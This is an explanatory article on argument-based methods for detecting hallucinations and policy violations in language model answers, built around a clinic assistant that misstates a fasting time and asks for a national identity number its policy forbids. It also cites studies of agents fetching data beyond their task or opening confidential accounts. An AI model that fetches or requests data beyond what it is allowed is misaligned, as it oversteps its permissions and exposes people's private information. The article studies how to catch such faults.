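# Argument-based checks for factual errors and policy violations in language model outputs

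## What is checked in a model's answer, and by what kinds of argument

A language model's answer can be fluent and still contain statements that are false or that its source documents don't support. A model may also break the rules of the organisation it works for, for instance by asking a customer for data it has no permission to collect. Argument-based checks look for these faults by setting out reasons for and against each statement or request, then resolving the conflict with a procedure that other people can inspect. The procedure may be a scoring formula, a debate between several copies of a model, or a logic engine.

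For example, a clinic might use an assistant to book and move appointments. A patient wants to move a scan and asks what to expect. The assistant replies that the scan takes 20 minutes, that the patient must fast for 12 hours beforehand, and that parking is free. It then asks for the patient's national identity number to move the appointment. The clinic has given the assistant a leaflet and a written policy. The leaflet lists 20 minutes for the scan and 6 hours for the fast, and neither document mentions parking. The policy allows the assistant to collect only a name and a date of birth when changing an appointment.

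### Kinds of fault

The reply makes three *claims*, statements that a reader can judge true or false one at a time. The claim about the scan's length is *grounded*, meaning that it follows from the documents the clinic supplied. It could still be false, for example if the clinic installed a slower scanner last month and nobody reprinted the leaflet. A true claim can also contradict the documents. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the Games took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is true but contradicts it.

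Researchers disagree about which of these failures to call *hallucination*. Bang and colleagues reserve the term for text that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data. By their definition, a model whose training ended in 2023 is out of date, but not hallucinating, if it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Games. A wider definition suits a clinic better. It covers any claim presented as fact that is false or that the supplied documents do not support. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition shapes what a benchmark measures. Two published hallucination rates may be impossible to compare because they have different reference points.

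Of the other two claims, the one about a 12-hour fast contradicts the leaflet, while the one about free parking is only unsupported and may well be true. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls the confusion of these two cases the most persistent semantic problem in one branch of the field. Checkers search a database of facts for support and, when they find none, take that as evidence that the claim is false.

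*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) shows how much the distinction between contradicted and unsupported claims matters. It evaluates eight systems that retrieve legal texts and answer from them. One of these, built on GPT-5, wrote about 9.5 claims per answer on questions about the EU's data protection regulation. About 5.6% of its claims were contradicted or unsupported, but only 1.5% were contradicted. At least one claim of either kind appeared in 36.2% of its answers. The rate per answer is higher mostly because each answer contains many claims. If errors fell independently on claims at the 5.6% rate, about 42% of answers of that length would contain at least one. A second set of questions, on a civil code in French, is harder to use because the contradicted-only rate for several systems exceeds the rate for both kinds together, which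 is impossible under the paper's own definitions.

An answer counted as "supported" can relate to its source in several ways. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, asked four commercial systems for a fictional company's revenue. One repeated the figure in the report, another rounded it, and another treated "revenue" as "total revenue" without stating that assumption. All of them would pass a yes-or-no test of groundedness. In the clinic example, suppose the assistant had told the patient to allow 20 minutes for the visit. The leaflet supports that only if check-in and changing take no time.

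The request for an identity number is a *policy violation*, an answer or action that breaks a written rule set for the system. It is not a factual error, because a question is neither true nor false and no leaflet can contradict it. A fully accurate answer can also violate a policy. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) mention a medical chatbot that may give guidance on appointments but may not diagnose, so even a correct diagnosis would break the rule. An answer can also violate a policy by leaving out something it was required to include. Liu and colleagues paired each of 900 test queries with one list of what the reply had to provide and another of what it had to avoid, and found that the replies that failed had usually satisfied one list and missed the other.

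The larger finding is that five models failed 2.4% to 4.2% of the time when one rule applied to a query, but 15.9% to 49.3% of the time when several did. The companies were invented and a model graded the replies, so the size of the gap is better evidence than the exact failure rates.

Some violations cannot be detected from the text alone. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) uses the term "policy-invisible violations" for cases where the deciding fact is in the organisation's records but not in anything the model can see. For example, if a clinic may discuss an appointment only with the patient or a registered carer, a message about it to the patient's brother is a breach unless he is a registered carer, and arguments about the message's wording cannot establish whether he is.

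### Asking for data and giving it away

An *impermissible data request* is a model's question to a user or call to a tool that seeks data the policy does not allow for the task. Privacy research has paid more attention to the opposite flow, in which a model passes on data it already has. For example, the tool calls examined in *ToolMinimize* (2026) contained an average of 5.88 sensitive items, about 3.7 of them unnecessary for the task.

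Checking only a model's final reply can miss private data that the model fetched unnecessarily but did not disclose. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent (a model that acts through tools) that needs one vital sign but also fetches the patient's national identity number and home address. Across 1,182 cases and ten models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, agents fetched data outside the task's scope in 6.8% to 52% of cases. Models that completed more tasks also tended to fetch more of this data, so the low figures partly reflect agents that completed few tasks.

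A check should not flag every question about personal data. *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three routes to the same missing fact: ask the user, read a public page, or open a confidential account. It ranked asking the user as the least intrusive. Without privacy guidance, five open-weight models still opened the confidential account in an average of 30% of successful runs. The clinic's assistant was right to ask the patient for information, but it asked for an item that the policy does not allow for moving an appointment.

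### Splitting the answer

Checks of this kind need a list to work on, so the first step turns the reply into separate items.

| Item | Kind | What the documents hold | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scan takes 20 minutes | claim | leaflet: 20 minutes | grounded |
| The patient must fast for 12 hours before the scan | claim | leaflet: six hours | contradicted |
| Parking at the clinic is free | claim | nothing | unsupported |
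| Give a national identity number to move the appointment | request | policy: name and date of birth only | policy violation |

A language model usually splits the answer into claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) proposes a method called Claimify, in which the model takes the answer one sentence at a time. It first discards anything that can't be verified. It then drops the sentence if it is ambiguous and the surrounding text can't resolve the ambiguity. Finally, it rewrites what remains as claims that make sense on their own.

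Many such pipelines would discard the fourth row of the table because it is a question. Factcheck-GPT, one of the methods Metropolitansky and Larson compared, classifies questions as non-claims, and the extraction prompt in *PaperTrail* (2026) requires that a claim be a statement and not a question. This is sensible for fact-checking, but in the clinic it removes the policy violation before the check begins, so requests need their own list. Grammar is a poor guide to what belongs on that list. "I need your identity number to move the appointment" is grammatically a statement, but it contains both a request and a false claim about the rules.

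Extraction also introduces errors. A capable model may correct a mistake as it copies a claim. If it changes "12 hours" to "six hours", the checker will pass the corrected claim, although the patient saw the original. The extraction prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore instructs the model to extract each claim exactly as written, even if it is implausible or contradictory.

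Copying a sentence exactly can lose context, since its meaning often depends on the sentences around it. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. If the claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker may find evidence that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and mark the claim false, although the original sentence was right. The clinic example is more dangerous because, if the words "before the scan" are missing, a checker could accept the claim that the patient must fast for 12 hours on the basis of a leaflet about a blood test.

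They also devised a way to measure this damage. For each claim, they wrote a second version with as much context restored as possible, searched for evidence on each version separately, and compared the verdicts. Across the four extraction methods they tested, restoring the context changed the verdict for between 11.5% and 13.5% of claims. Claimify did best by a small margin on both search engines. It puts words it inferred from context in square brackets, so that readers can tell them from what the answer contained.

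A claim that keeps its context can still mislead if the evidence for it leaves out a condition. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) has a separate label for evidence that supports a claim when read alone but not once the omitted condition is included. For example, a leaflet line giving six hours would be such evidence if the next line exempted diabetic patients.

Splitting too little can also cause errors. In an error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found compound statements that were left whole and then passed on partial evidence. For example, "the scan takes 20 minutes and parking is free" might pass when the leaflet supports only one of the two claims. But splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson note that a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York can be split until it yields "California exists". Kekatos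 and colleagues judge the evidence mixed on whether splitting improves accuracy. In the 121 works they reviewed, they found no criterion for when splitting preserves truth.

### Arguments, and the judge they compete with

In these methods, an *argument* is a statement offered as a reason. It *supports* another statement if accepting the argument makes that statement more credible, and *attacks* it if accepting the argument makes it less credible. For example, "some procedures need an overnight fast" weakly supports the claim that a scan requires a 12-hour fast, while "the leaflet for this scan gives six hours" attacks it. Arguments can also attack each other. "The leaflet is older than the clinic's current instructions" attacks the argument from the leaflet rather than the 12-hour claim itself. An *argument graph* links all these statements to show which ones support or attack which others.

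The purpose of a check determines which arguments may enter the graph. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes judging a claim by itself from judging it given a context that the checker assumes to be truthful. The second task is close to testing groundedness, so the remark about the leaflet's age does not belong in the graph there, though it could decide the result of a test of truth.

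An alternative to argument-based checks is to ask a language model for a verdict and accept its answer. Such a *model judge* is the usual baseline. It takes little compute and can check for policy violations as well as factual errors. For example, *AdaGuard* (2026) prompts a model to work through a numbered list of policies, reason about each from its text alone, and return "compliance" or "violation" for each one.

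Judges of this kind can be swayed by the order of the answers and by the labels attached to them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) presented judges with pairs of answers and then swapped the order. The smallest model changed 32% of its verdicts, and MiniMax-M2.7, one of the strongest, changed 14.7%. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) kept two summaries fixed and changed only their labels, such as which one was attributed to a language model. Both the verdicts and the written justifications shifted in the direction the labels suggested, which makes it harder to audit a judge by reading its reasons.

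Running a judge repeatedly or adding more judges helps only to a limited extent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran the same judge on the same input many times and found that a majority vote needed 11 runs, on average, to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict of 50 runs. The resulting verdict is stable but may still be wrong. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that juries of models gained little because their members tended to be wrong on the same cases. Most of these figures come from judges choosing between two texts. The order of the texts can't affect a judge ruling on a single claim, but its verdict can still vary between runs or depend on an irrelevant label.

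Explicit arguments are meant to supply what Kekatos and colleagues call a *warrant*, a record, separate from the verdict, of which document settled the question and what would have had to be different for the verdict to change. Without one, they write, "the confident mistakes look exactly like the correct answers." In the clinic, a warrant for rejecting the 12-hour fast would point to the line in the leaflet. A nurse who knew the leaflet was obsolete could add that fact as an attack and have the verdict recomputed. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) sketches a similar case, in which a physician adds a contraindication and the recommendation of a drug may change. The paper is a proposal, and it raises the question of whether inspecting and correcting arguments would take longer than doing the work unaided.

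Accuracy is a weaker reason to use argument-based checks. Freedman and colleagues compared their argument-based method with direct questioning and step-by-step prompting on three sets of claims, and found performance comparable. They could, however, guarantee that a change to the graph, such as an added supporting argument, has a measurable effect on the result. This guarantee applies only once the graph exists. If a model invents an argument, the calculation weighs it like any other, which is why Vasileiou and colleagues want every argument to cite the passage it came from.

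### Three ways to settle a conflict

A *scoring formula* combines the *base scores* of the arguments into a *strength* for the claim. Each base score is a number between 0 and 1 for how convincing an argument is before counting its supporters and attackers. In the system of Freedman and colleagues, a language model writes the arguments and assigns their base scores, and a claim counts as true if its strength is above 0.5. The formula is deterministic, so the same graph always gives the same answer, but it is harder to tell whether the base scores are meaningful.

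In a *debate*, several model instances exchange arguments, and then a judge or a vote decides the verdict. One instance might defend the 12-hour fast while another cites the leaflet against it, and each can answer the other's last point. This exchange can raise objections that a single pass would not have produced. But a model, or several, still makes the final judgement, so the weaknesses of model judges still apply.

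A *logic engine* needs text translated into formal statements. In a *neuro-symbolic check*, a language model does the translation, and a program called a *solver* decides whether the statements are consistent or whether one follows from another. The clinic's policy suits this method well because it allows only name and date of birth, so the request for an identity number is a violation. Real policies have exceptions, which some engines handle with *defeasible rules*, which hold unless a stronger reason defeats them. These checks can be strict. Kekatos and colleagues cite VeriFin, a checker of financial claims that accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while rival methods accepted between 6 and 92.

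The solver checks only the formulas, not the sentences they were translated from, so a poor translation can hide a contradiction. Suppose the model translates the leaflet as "the patient fasts for at least 6 hours" and the reply as "the patient fasts for at least 12". The solver reports no conflict, because a 12-hour fast satisfies both. If the model had written "the required minimum is 6" and "the required minimum is 12", the solver would have found the contradiction. Both translations look reasonable, so the error is hard to spot by reading them.

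### Counting a check's errors

Evaluating any of these methods requires testing it on items whose faults are already known. For example, the clinic's staff might label 100 claims from the assistant's replies, find 20 faulty, and then run a check on all 100.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Passed | 5 | 72 | 77 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

*Recall* is the share of real faults that the check flags, 15 of 20, or 75%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound items that it flags, 8 of 80, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are real faults, 15 of 23, or about 65%. Precision also depends on how common faults are, so it would drop if the assistant made fewer faults and the check stayed the same.

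Three further measures each summarize the table in one number. *F1* is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which is 0.70 here. It does not count the 72 sound claims that the check rightly passed. *Accuracy* is the share of all claims the check gets right, 87 of 100. A check that never flagged anything would be useless but would still score 80% accuracy on these claims. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging recall with the share of sound claims passed. The clinic's check scores 82.5% on this measure, and the one that never flags anything scores 50%.

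The choice of measure can hide a near-total failure. Metropolitansky and Larson tested whether extraction methods could tell sentences that contain factual claims from sentences that do not, so a "positive" in their tables is a sentence with a claim rather than a sentence with an error. One method, DnD, has no instructions for sentences without claims. It identified 99.6% of the sentences with claims but correctly excluded only 2.7% of those without. Its F1 was 77.5%, but averaging the two rates gives a balanced accuracy of 51%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

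## Scoring arguments for and against a claim

Most systems that score arguments with a formula build on ArgLLM (short for "argumentative large language model"), which Freedman and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025. ArgLLM checks one claim at a time, in four steps.

1. A language model writes one short argument supporting the claim and one attacking it. The prompt tells it to return "N/A" if it has no convincing argument for a side.
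2. In a separate prompt, the model gives each argument a base score between 0% and 100%. This single number has to cover both how well the argument bears on the claim and whether the argument is itself correct.
3. A formula called DF-QuAD combines the base scores into a strength for the claim.
4. ArgLLM calls the claim true if its strength is above 0.5 and false otherwise. Freedman and colleagues chose this cut-off because it suited the task, and did not tune it.

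The claim needs a base score too, and they tried two ways of setting it. One was a neutral 0.5, which makes the verdict depend only on the arguments. The other was the model's stated confidence that the claim is true, which the arguments then raise or lower. They also tried a deeper tree, in which each of the two arguments has one argument supporting it and one attacking it, for a total of seven statements including the claim.

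ArgLLM takes its arguments from what the model learned in training and any background text in the prompt. It does not search for evidence, so someone would have to put the leaflet in the prompt to check the clinic assistant's reply against it.

### The DF-QuAD formula

DF-QuAD stands for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate" and dates from 2016. It first merges all the arguments on one side into a single number. If the supporters have strengths $v_1$ to $v_n$, their joint strength is

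$$F(v_1,\dots,v_n) = 1-(1-v_1)(1-v_2)\cdots(1-v_n)$$

A side with no arguments gets 0. The same function gives the joint strength of the attackers. Call joint support $v_s$, joint attack $v_a$ and the claim's base score $v_0$. The claim's strength is then

$$\sigma = \begin{cases} v_0 - v_0\,(v_a - v_s) & \text{if } v_a > v_s \\ v_0 + (1-v_0)\,(v_s - v_a) & \text{if } v_s > v_a \\ v_0 & \text{if } v_a = v_s \end{cases}$$

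The claim's score moves from its base score towards 1 if the arguments for it are stronger, or towards 0 if the arguments against it are stronger. It moves by a fraction of that distance equal to the difference in strength between the two sides. In a deeper tree, the calculation starts with the outermost arguments, whose strength is their base score, and works inwards.

Suppose the claim "the patient must fast for 12 hours" starts at a neutral score of 0.5. Its attacker, "the leaflet for this scan gives six hours", has a base score of 0.8, and its supporter, "some procedures need an overnight fast", has a base score of 0.6. The attacker's score is 0.2 higher, so the claim's score falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. The resulting verdict of "false" is correct.

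Suppose the model writes a second supporter, "patients often have to go without food overnight before a procedure", and also scores it 0.6. Joint support rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. Support is now stronger by 0.04, and the claim's score rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.52. The verdict changes to "true", although the second supporter only repeats the first in other words.

This happens because the formula treats repeated reasons as independent. If a base score of 0.6 means a 40% chance that the reason fails, two independent reasons would both fail 16% of the time, which gives a joint strength of 0.84. But a paraphrase fails whenever the original does, so the chance that both fail is still 40%. Even a weak supporting argument, scored at 0.3, reaches a joint strength of 0.83 when it appears in five versions, which is enough to outweigh the leaflet.

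Using a different formula may not help. Freedman and colleagues also tested the quadratic energy model, which adds the strengths on each side instead of multiplying them. With the same numbers, the fasting claim scores about 0.48 before the paraphrase and 0.57 after it, so the verdict still flips. The original ArgLLM mostly avoids the problem because it allows only one supporter and one attacker per statement. Later systems allow more, so they have to deal with it.

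### How much the arguments added in 2024

Freedman and colleagues found comparable accuracy on three sets of 500 claims, each half true and half false. One set drew on common misconceptions, another on questions that require combining several facts, and the third on medical licensing exams, with case background included in the prompt. The models they tested are now old, so the comparison between methods matters more than the scores.

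With GPT-4o mini, the best ArgLLM variant scored higher than a direct question on the misconceptions (0.81 vs. 0.78), but lower on the multi-fact claims (0.75 vs. 0.77) and the medical claims (0.71 vs. 0.74). On sets of this size, gaps of two or three points could easily be chance.

The larger GPT-4o was tested only on the medical claims. Its accuracy was 0.85 when it was asked directly and at best 0.83 with arguments, and that best result required starting from GPT-4o's own confidence in the claim. With a neutral starting score of 0.5, so that the result depended only on the arguments, accuracy was 0.74 with two arguments and 0.76 with six.

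When the claim started from the model's confidence, nearly all of the accuracy came from that confidence score rather than from the arguments. One of the paper's baselines turns the same score into a verdict without any arguments. Compared with that baseline, adding a supporter and an attacker changed accuracy by between −4 and +4 points across the 22 combinations of model and dataset, with an average change of about 0.3 points.

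That also weakens the explanation. If the model had given the fasting claim a base score of 0.7, the original two arguments would have lowered it only to 0.56, and ArgLLM would have classified the claim as true. A reader would see that the leaflet argument outweighed its rival, but the claim would still be accepted because of a base score that nothing in the graph explains.

The wording of the prompts mattered more than the arguments did. In a pilot with two models and two of the datasets, Freedman and colleagues kept the argument-writing prompt fixed and swapped the scoring prompt. Average accuracy for the variant that starts from the model's confidence ranged from 0.591 to 0.675. Anyone building such a check can expect to spend time on the scoring prompt, and it is better to choose that prompt using claims that aren't in the final test.

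### Contesting a verdict

The better case for ArgLLM is *contestability*, meaning a person who disagrees with the verdict can change the graph and know which way the result will move. Freedman and colleagues define contestability with two properties, both of which depend on whether an argument helps the claim (*pro*) or hurts it (*con*). An argument is pro if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks and con if the number is odd, so an argument that attacks one of the claim's attackers is pro.

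*Base score contestability* means that raising a pro argument's base score never lowers the claim's strength, and raising a con argument's base score never increases it. *Argument relation contestability* means that adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and adding a con argument never increases it. Freedman and colleagues prove that DF-QuAD has both properties.

In one of the paper's examples, ArgLLM wrongly rejected a true claim because an attacking argument had a base score of 0.9. A user who spotted the fallacy could lower that score to 0.5, which changed the verdict to "true". The nurse who knows that the leaflet is obsolete would instead add an attack on the leaflet argument, with a score of, say, 0.9. The leaflet argument's score then drops from 0.8 to 0.08, and the score of the fasting claim, which has a single supporter, rises from 0.40 to 0.76.

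However, both properties allow an edit to leave the claim's strength unchanged. For example, if one attacker already has a strength of 1, the joint attack is also 1, and adding more attackers has no effect. The quadratic energy model satisfies stricter versions of both properties, in which every such edit changes the claim's strength unless it is already 0 or 1. Neither formula guarantees that an edit will change the strength enough to change the verdict.

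The properties also hold regardless of who makes the edit or whether they are right, so a mistaken user can move the claim's score in the wrong direction as reliably as the nurse can improve it. The paraphrase problem is one example, because DF-QuAD counts a repeated supporting argument as a new one and never lowers the claim's score for it.

Dejl, Gorur and Toni (2026), in *ArgLLM-App*, turned the method into a web application. Users see the graph and can change an argument's base score with a slider or add supporters and attackers. They can also type new information into a chat, which the system turns into arguments, or upload trusted PDFs for the model to use when it writes the graph. The application recalculates the verdict after each edit. To avoid overloading users, Dejl and colleagues limited the graph to two layers of arguments, with up to four supporters and four attackers per statement.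 A single claim can still have 72 arguments, more than a nurse could read before answering a patient. The paper doesn't test whether people catch more errors when they use the tool.

A verdict can follow correctly from its arguments and still be false, because the model may have invented those arguments. If the model makes up a supporting argument such as "the clinic's website asks for 12 hours" and scores it 0.9, joint support for the fasting claim becomes 0.96, and the claim's score rises to 0.58. The arithmetic is correct, and the graph shows exactly why the claim passed. A reader can use the graph to find the invented argument and look for the website, but the graph may simply reassure readers who don't check.

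### Learning the base scores

ArgLLM prompts a model for base scores and uses the numbers it writes. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, May 2026) instead trains a model to produce these scores. In its system, inference-time argumentation, every claim starts at 0.5, and the model can write any number of supporters and attackers in a single layer. The system labels a claim false if its final strength is at most 1/3, true if it is at least 2/3, and uncertain in between.

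With the third verdict, the clinic example's claim about free parking would be called uncertain if the model produced no arguments for or against it, because its score would stay at 0.5. That verdict fits an unsupported claim well. The fasting claim would also be uncertain, at both 0.40 and 0.52, so the paraphrase would no longer change the verdict, but the check would miss the contradiction with the leaflet.

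The scorer is a language model, Qwen3-8B, with a small network attached that turns its internal representation of an argument into a number between 0 and 1. Training has two phases. In the first, only the small network learns, by imitating the scores that Qwen3-8B gives when prompted. In the second, the system scores all the arguments about a claim, uses DF-QuAD to combine the scores into a strength for the claim, and compares that strength with a target of 1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one and 0.5 for an uncertain one. DF-QuAD is differentiable, so the training procedure can trace the error back through the formula and adjust the scores that caused it, which means people have to label only the claims and not the individual arguments.

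Two optional additions shape the scores more directly. One penalises the scorer for giving different scores to paraphrases of the same argument, and the other for ranking GPT-5's arguments differently from their intended order of strength.

Freedman and colleagues tested the system on two sets of claims. One has 750 claims, split evenly between true, false and uncertain. The other has 1,746 real-world claims from a fact-checking collection called AVeriTeC. Most of the AVeriTeC claims are false, so for that set they report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share correct in each of the three classes. Guessing would score about 0.33 on either set. The table shows the main results and two tests of the scores themselves.

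| Method, all with Qwen3-8B | 750 claims | AVeriTeC | Variance across paraphrases | Agreement with intended ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, no training | 0.635 | 0.454 | | |
| Direct question, fine-tuned on labels | 0.659 | 0.446 | | |
| Direct question, reinforcement learning | 0.592 | 0.485 | | |
| Arguments, prompted scores | 0.585 | 0.406 | 0.013 | 0.878 |
| Arguments, scorer A | 0.677 | 0.460 | 0.008 | 0.709 |
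| Arguments, scorer B | 0.590 | 0.471 | 0.005 | 0.944 |

Scorer A learned from arguments that GPT-5 wrote, without the two optional penalties. Scorer B learned from Qwen3-8B's own arguments, with both penalties.

In the main comparison, the argument-based method scores 0.677 on the first set, against 0.659 for the best direct method, and 0.471 on AVeriTeC, against 0.485. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so neither gap is clear evidence that one approach is better. The two argument-based figures also come from different scorers. Using a single scorer for both sets would give 0.677 and 0.460 with scorer A, or 0.590 and 0.471 with scorer B. On the first set, scorer B does worse than Qwen3-8B does with no training.

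Training clearly helped relative to prompted scores, at least for scorer A. After the first phase alone, scorer A reached 0.588 on the first set, so almost all of the gain came from learning through DF-QuAD. Gains were smaller with a different model, Gemma-4-E4B. Its best trained scorers reached 0.517 and 0.404 on the two sets, compared with 0.492 and 0.370 for the best untrained argument methods, and asking directly still did better on both.

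The results also depend on choices that might seem minor. When Freedman and colleagues added both penalties to scorer A, its accuracy on the first set fell to 0.584. The same configuration scored 0.680 when they trained it with the quadratic energy model instead of DF-QuAD.

They also trained the argument writer, rewarding it when its arguments led to the right verdict. With a scorer that was prompted rather than trained, this raised accuracy from 0.585 to 0.591 on the first set and from 0.406 to 0.426 on AVeriTeC. Combining the trained writer with a trained scorer gave slightly lower results than training the scorer alone. They suggest the scorer may have been less accurate on arguments unlike those it was trained on.

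For the paraphrase test, GPT-5 reworded 150 arguments three times each. The variance of the scores within each group fell from 0.013 with prompting (a typical spread of about 0.11) to between 0.005 and 0.008 with the trained scorers (a spread of 0.07 to 0.09). This is useful because a spread of 0.11 on one argument could change a close verdict. Scorer A improved even though it was trained without a penalty for inconsistency.

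But repeated reasons can change the verdict even when scores are consistent. In the fasting example, both versions of the supporter scored 0.6, and the verdict still flipped. A scorer that rates each argument separately can't detect that one repeats another. Inference-time argumentation prompts the model for as many "unique" arguments as it can find, so it relies on the model to avoid repetition.

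The ranking test results are more worrying for anyone who wants to read the scores as explanations. Scorer A, the most accurate on the first set, matched the intended order of arguments less well than the prompted scores (0.709 against 0.878). Training on verdicts alone rewards any scores that produce the right answer, including scores that no longer reflect how good each argument is. The intended order is a rough standard, because it came from GPT-5 and was checked only by removing the sets that another model ordered differently. Still, a nurse looking at scorer A's graph might see a weak argument with a high score and not know how to interpret it.

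The tests also don't show how well the system would handle a claim like the clinic's free parking, which the documents don't mention. The AVeriTeC claims labelled uncertain are those with conflicting evidence, and Freedman and colleagues left out the ones that lacked enough evidence. The uncertain claims in the other set come from a collection of controversial debate topics.

### Pooling arguments from several models

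Several models may miss fewer important arguments than a single model would. In *MArgE*, Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models to write up to three arguments each about a claim, then combined all the arguments in one graph. A fourth, stronger model, GPT-4o mini, scored the arguments, so no model graded its own. It chose a label for each argument from a seven-step scale, and the system converted the labels into base scores from 0.05 to 0.95.

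The MArgE experiments used the same three kinds of claims as the original ArgLLM experiments. The best versions of MArgE scored 0.837 on misconceptions, 0.804 on multi-fact claims and 0.733 on medical claims. GPT-4o mini alone scored 0.802, 0.794 and 0.760. The pooled arguments scored higher on the first two sets, though the lead on multi-fact claims amounts to about five claims in 500. On the medical claims, where the small models had the least knowledge, MArgE scored lower than GPT-4o mini, its own scorer.

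Those figures again depend on GPT-4o mini rating the claim itself as well as the arguments. With the claim's rating fixed at 0.5, the best results were 0.715, 0.695 and 0.580. On average, rating the claim added about 13 points, far more than any other design choice. As in ArgLLM, the graph helps, but less than a strong model's rating of the claim.

The prompts also let the small models' opinions affect the score. Two of the three models were told to write mostly supporting arguments if they judged the claim likely to be true, and mostly opposing ones if not. The number of arguments on each side therefore partly reflects the models' opinions, and DF-QuAD favors the side with more arguments. This may improve accuracy, but a reader could easily mistake three "agree" arguments from one model for three separate pieces of evidence.

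In MArgE, Ng and colleagues tried merging arguments from different models when their meanings were similar, which provides a direct test of whether repetition does harm. Merging lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points on average, whereas it should have raised accuracy if double counting were a serious problem. Merging may have discarded information carried by agreement between models, or it may sometimes have joined arguments that were really different. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it didn't test the effect of deliberately adding paraphrases. Repetition could also have a small average effect on ordinary claims but a large effect on close ones, like the fasting claim.

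Scoring each argument in its own prompt requires the scorer to process a lot of text. In a version with two small models, GPT-4o mini read about 3,600 to 4,000 tokens (word fragments) per claim with one layer of arguments, roughly eight times as many as when it judged an unscored debate between the same two models. A second layer raised that to about 12,000 or 13,000. When GPT-4o mini also rated the claim, the second layer improved accuracy by less than one point. Ng and colleagues estimate that scoring several arguments in one prompt would cut the scorer's input by about 70%, perhaps with some loss of accuracy.

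### Drawing arguments from retrieved sources

Pooling doesn't help if the relevant fact is missing from all the models. In *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, Gorur, Rago and Toni (2026) gave the models news coverage to use in their arguments. The claims were predictions about events, such as those on the forecasting site Metaculus, and they chose models whose training ended before the events. For each claim, a search found five relevant abstracts from *The New York Times* or *The Guardian*, dated before the question closed. The model then wrote arguments for and against the claim with the abstracts in its prompt.

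Retrieval usually helped on a set of 388 Metaculus questions. The largest gain was for Mistral-7B, a small open model, which went from 61% to 79% with retrieval from either *The New York Times* or *The Guardian* when the claim had a starting score of 0.5, one supporting argument and one attacking argument. Results were mixed on a larger set from Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site. In one configuration, Llama-3 fell from 75% to 44% with *New York Times* abstracts but scored 76% with *The Guardian*. Retrieval can evidently make results worse, so a check that uses it needs testing with the documents it will search.

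Gorur and colleagues also tried skipping the writing step and using each abstract as an argument, with a model deciding only whether it supported the claim, attacked it or did neither. This scored between 29% and 49% on Good Judgment Open. They suspect that the abstracts got very low base scores because a news summary isn't written as an argument. A clinic leaflet isn't either. A model may need to restate the instruction "Fast for six hours before the scan" as "the leaflet requires only six hours, so the 12-hour claim is wrong" before a scorer can rate it sensibly.

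Gorur and colleagues handle repetition more precisely when combining graphs from different models or sources. Their method merges two arguments that are similar enough in meaning if both support, or both attack, the same statement. The merged argument gets either the average or the maximum of the original base scores. In the fasting example, the two paraphrased supporters would become one, with a score of 0.6 either way. The claim's score would return to 0.40, and the verdict to "false". In their experiments, averaging was generally more accurate than taking the maximum.

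However, similarity of meaning doesn't reliably show whether two reasons are independent. If the leaflet and a separate instruction sheet from the radiology department both give six hours, the two arguments would read almost identically. The method would probably merge them, even though the second document adds evidence. Conversely, two arguments can look different but rest on the same outdated page. Gorur and colleagues found that the arguments models wrote from the two newspapers overlapped heavily, so using different sources doesn't guarantee different reasons. A clinic could reduce the risk of these errors by recording which document each argument came from and using that, as well as similarity, to decide which arguments to merge.

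### Scoring by tournament

A base score of 0.8 means little if the scorer gives 0.8 to almost everything. Comparing two arguments may be easier for a model than scoring each one. *ART* (Adaptive Reasoning Trees; Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a tournament in which a judge model compares every argument supporting a statement with every argument attacking it and picks the more persuasive of the two.

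The system then fits a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning wins and losses into ratings. It gives each argument a rating $\theta$ so that the probability of argument $a$ beating argument $b$ is

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{\theta_a}{\theta_a + \theta_b}$$

The ratings for all the arguments about a statement add up to 1. In the main version, an argument's new score is the average of its rating and its original base score. The rest of the calculation is equivalent to DF-QuAD.

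Suppose the judge prefers the leaflet argument to the general remark about overnight fasts. The winner of a single match gets a rating of 1 and the loser 0. This raises the leaflet argument from 0.8 to 0.9 and lowers the supporter from 0.6 to 0.3, so the fasting claim falls to 0.20. If the model adds its paraphrase and the leaflet argument beats that too, each supporter scores 0.3, their joint strength is 0.51, and the claim scores about 0.31, so the verdict is still "false". The tournament doesn't detect the repetition, but it lowers the score of both copies, so it would take seven of them to outweigh the leaflet argument.

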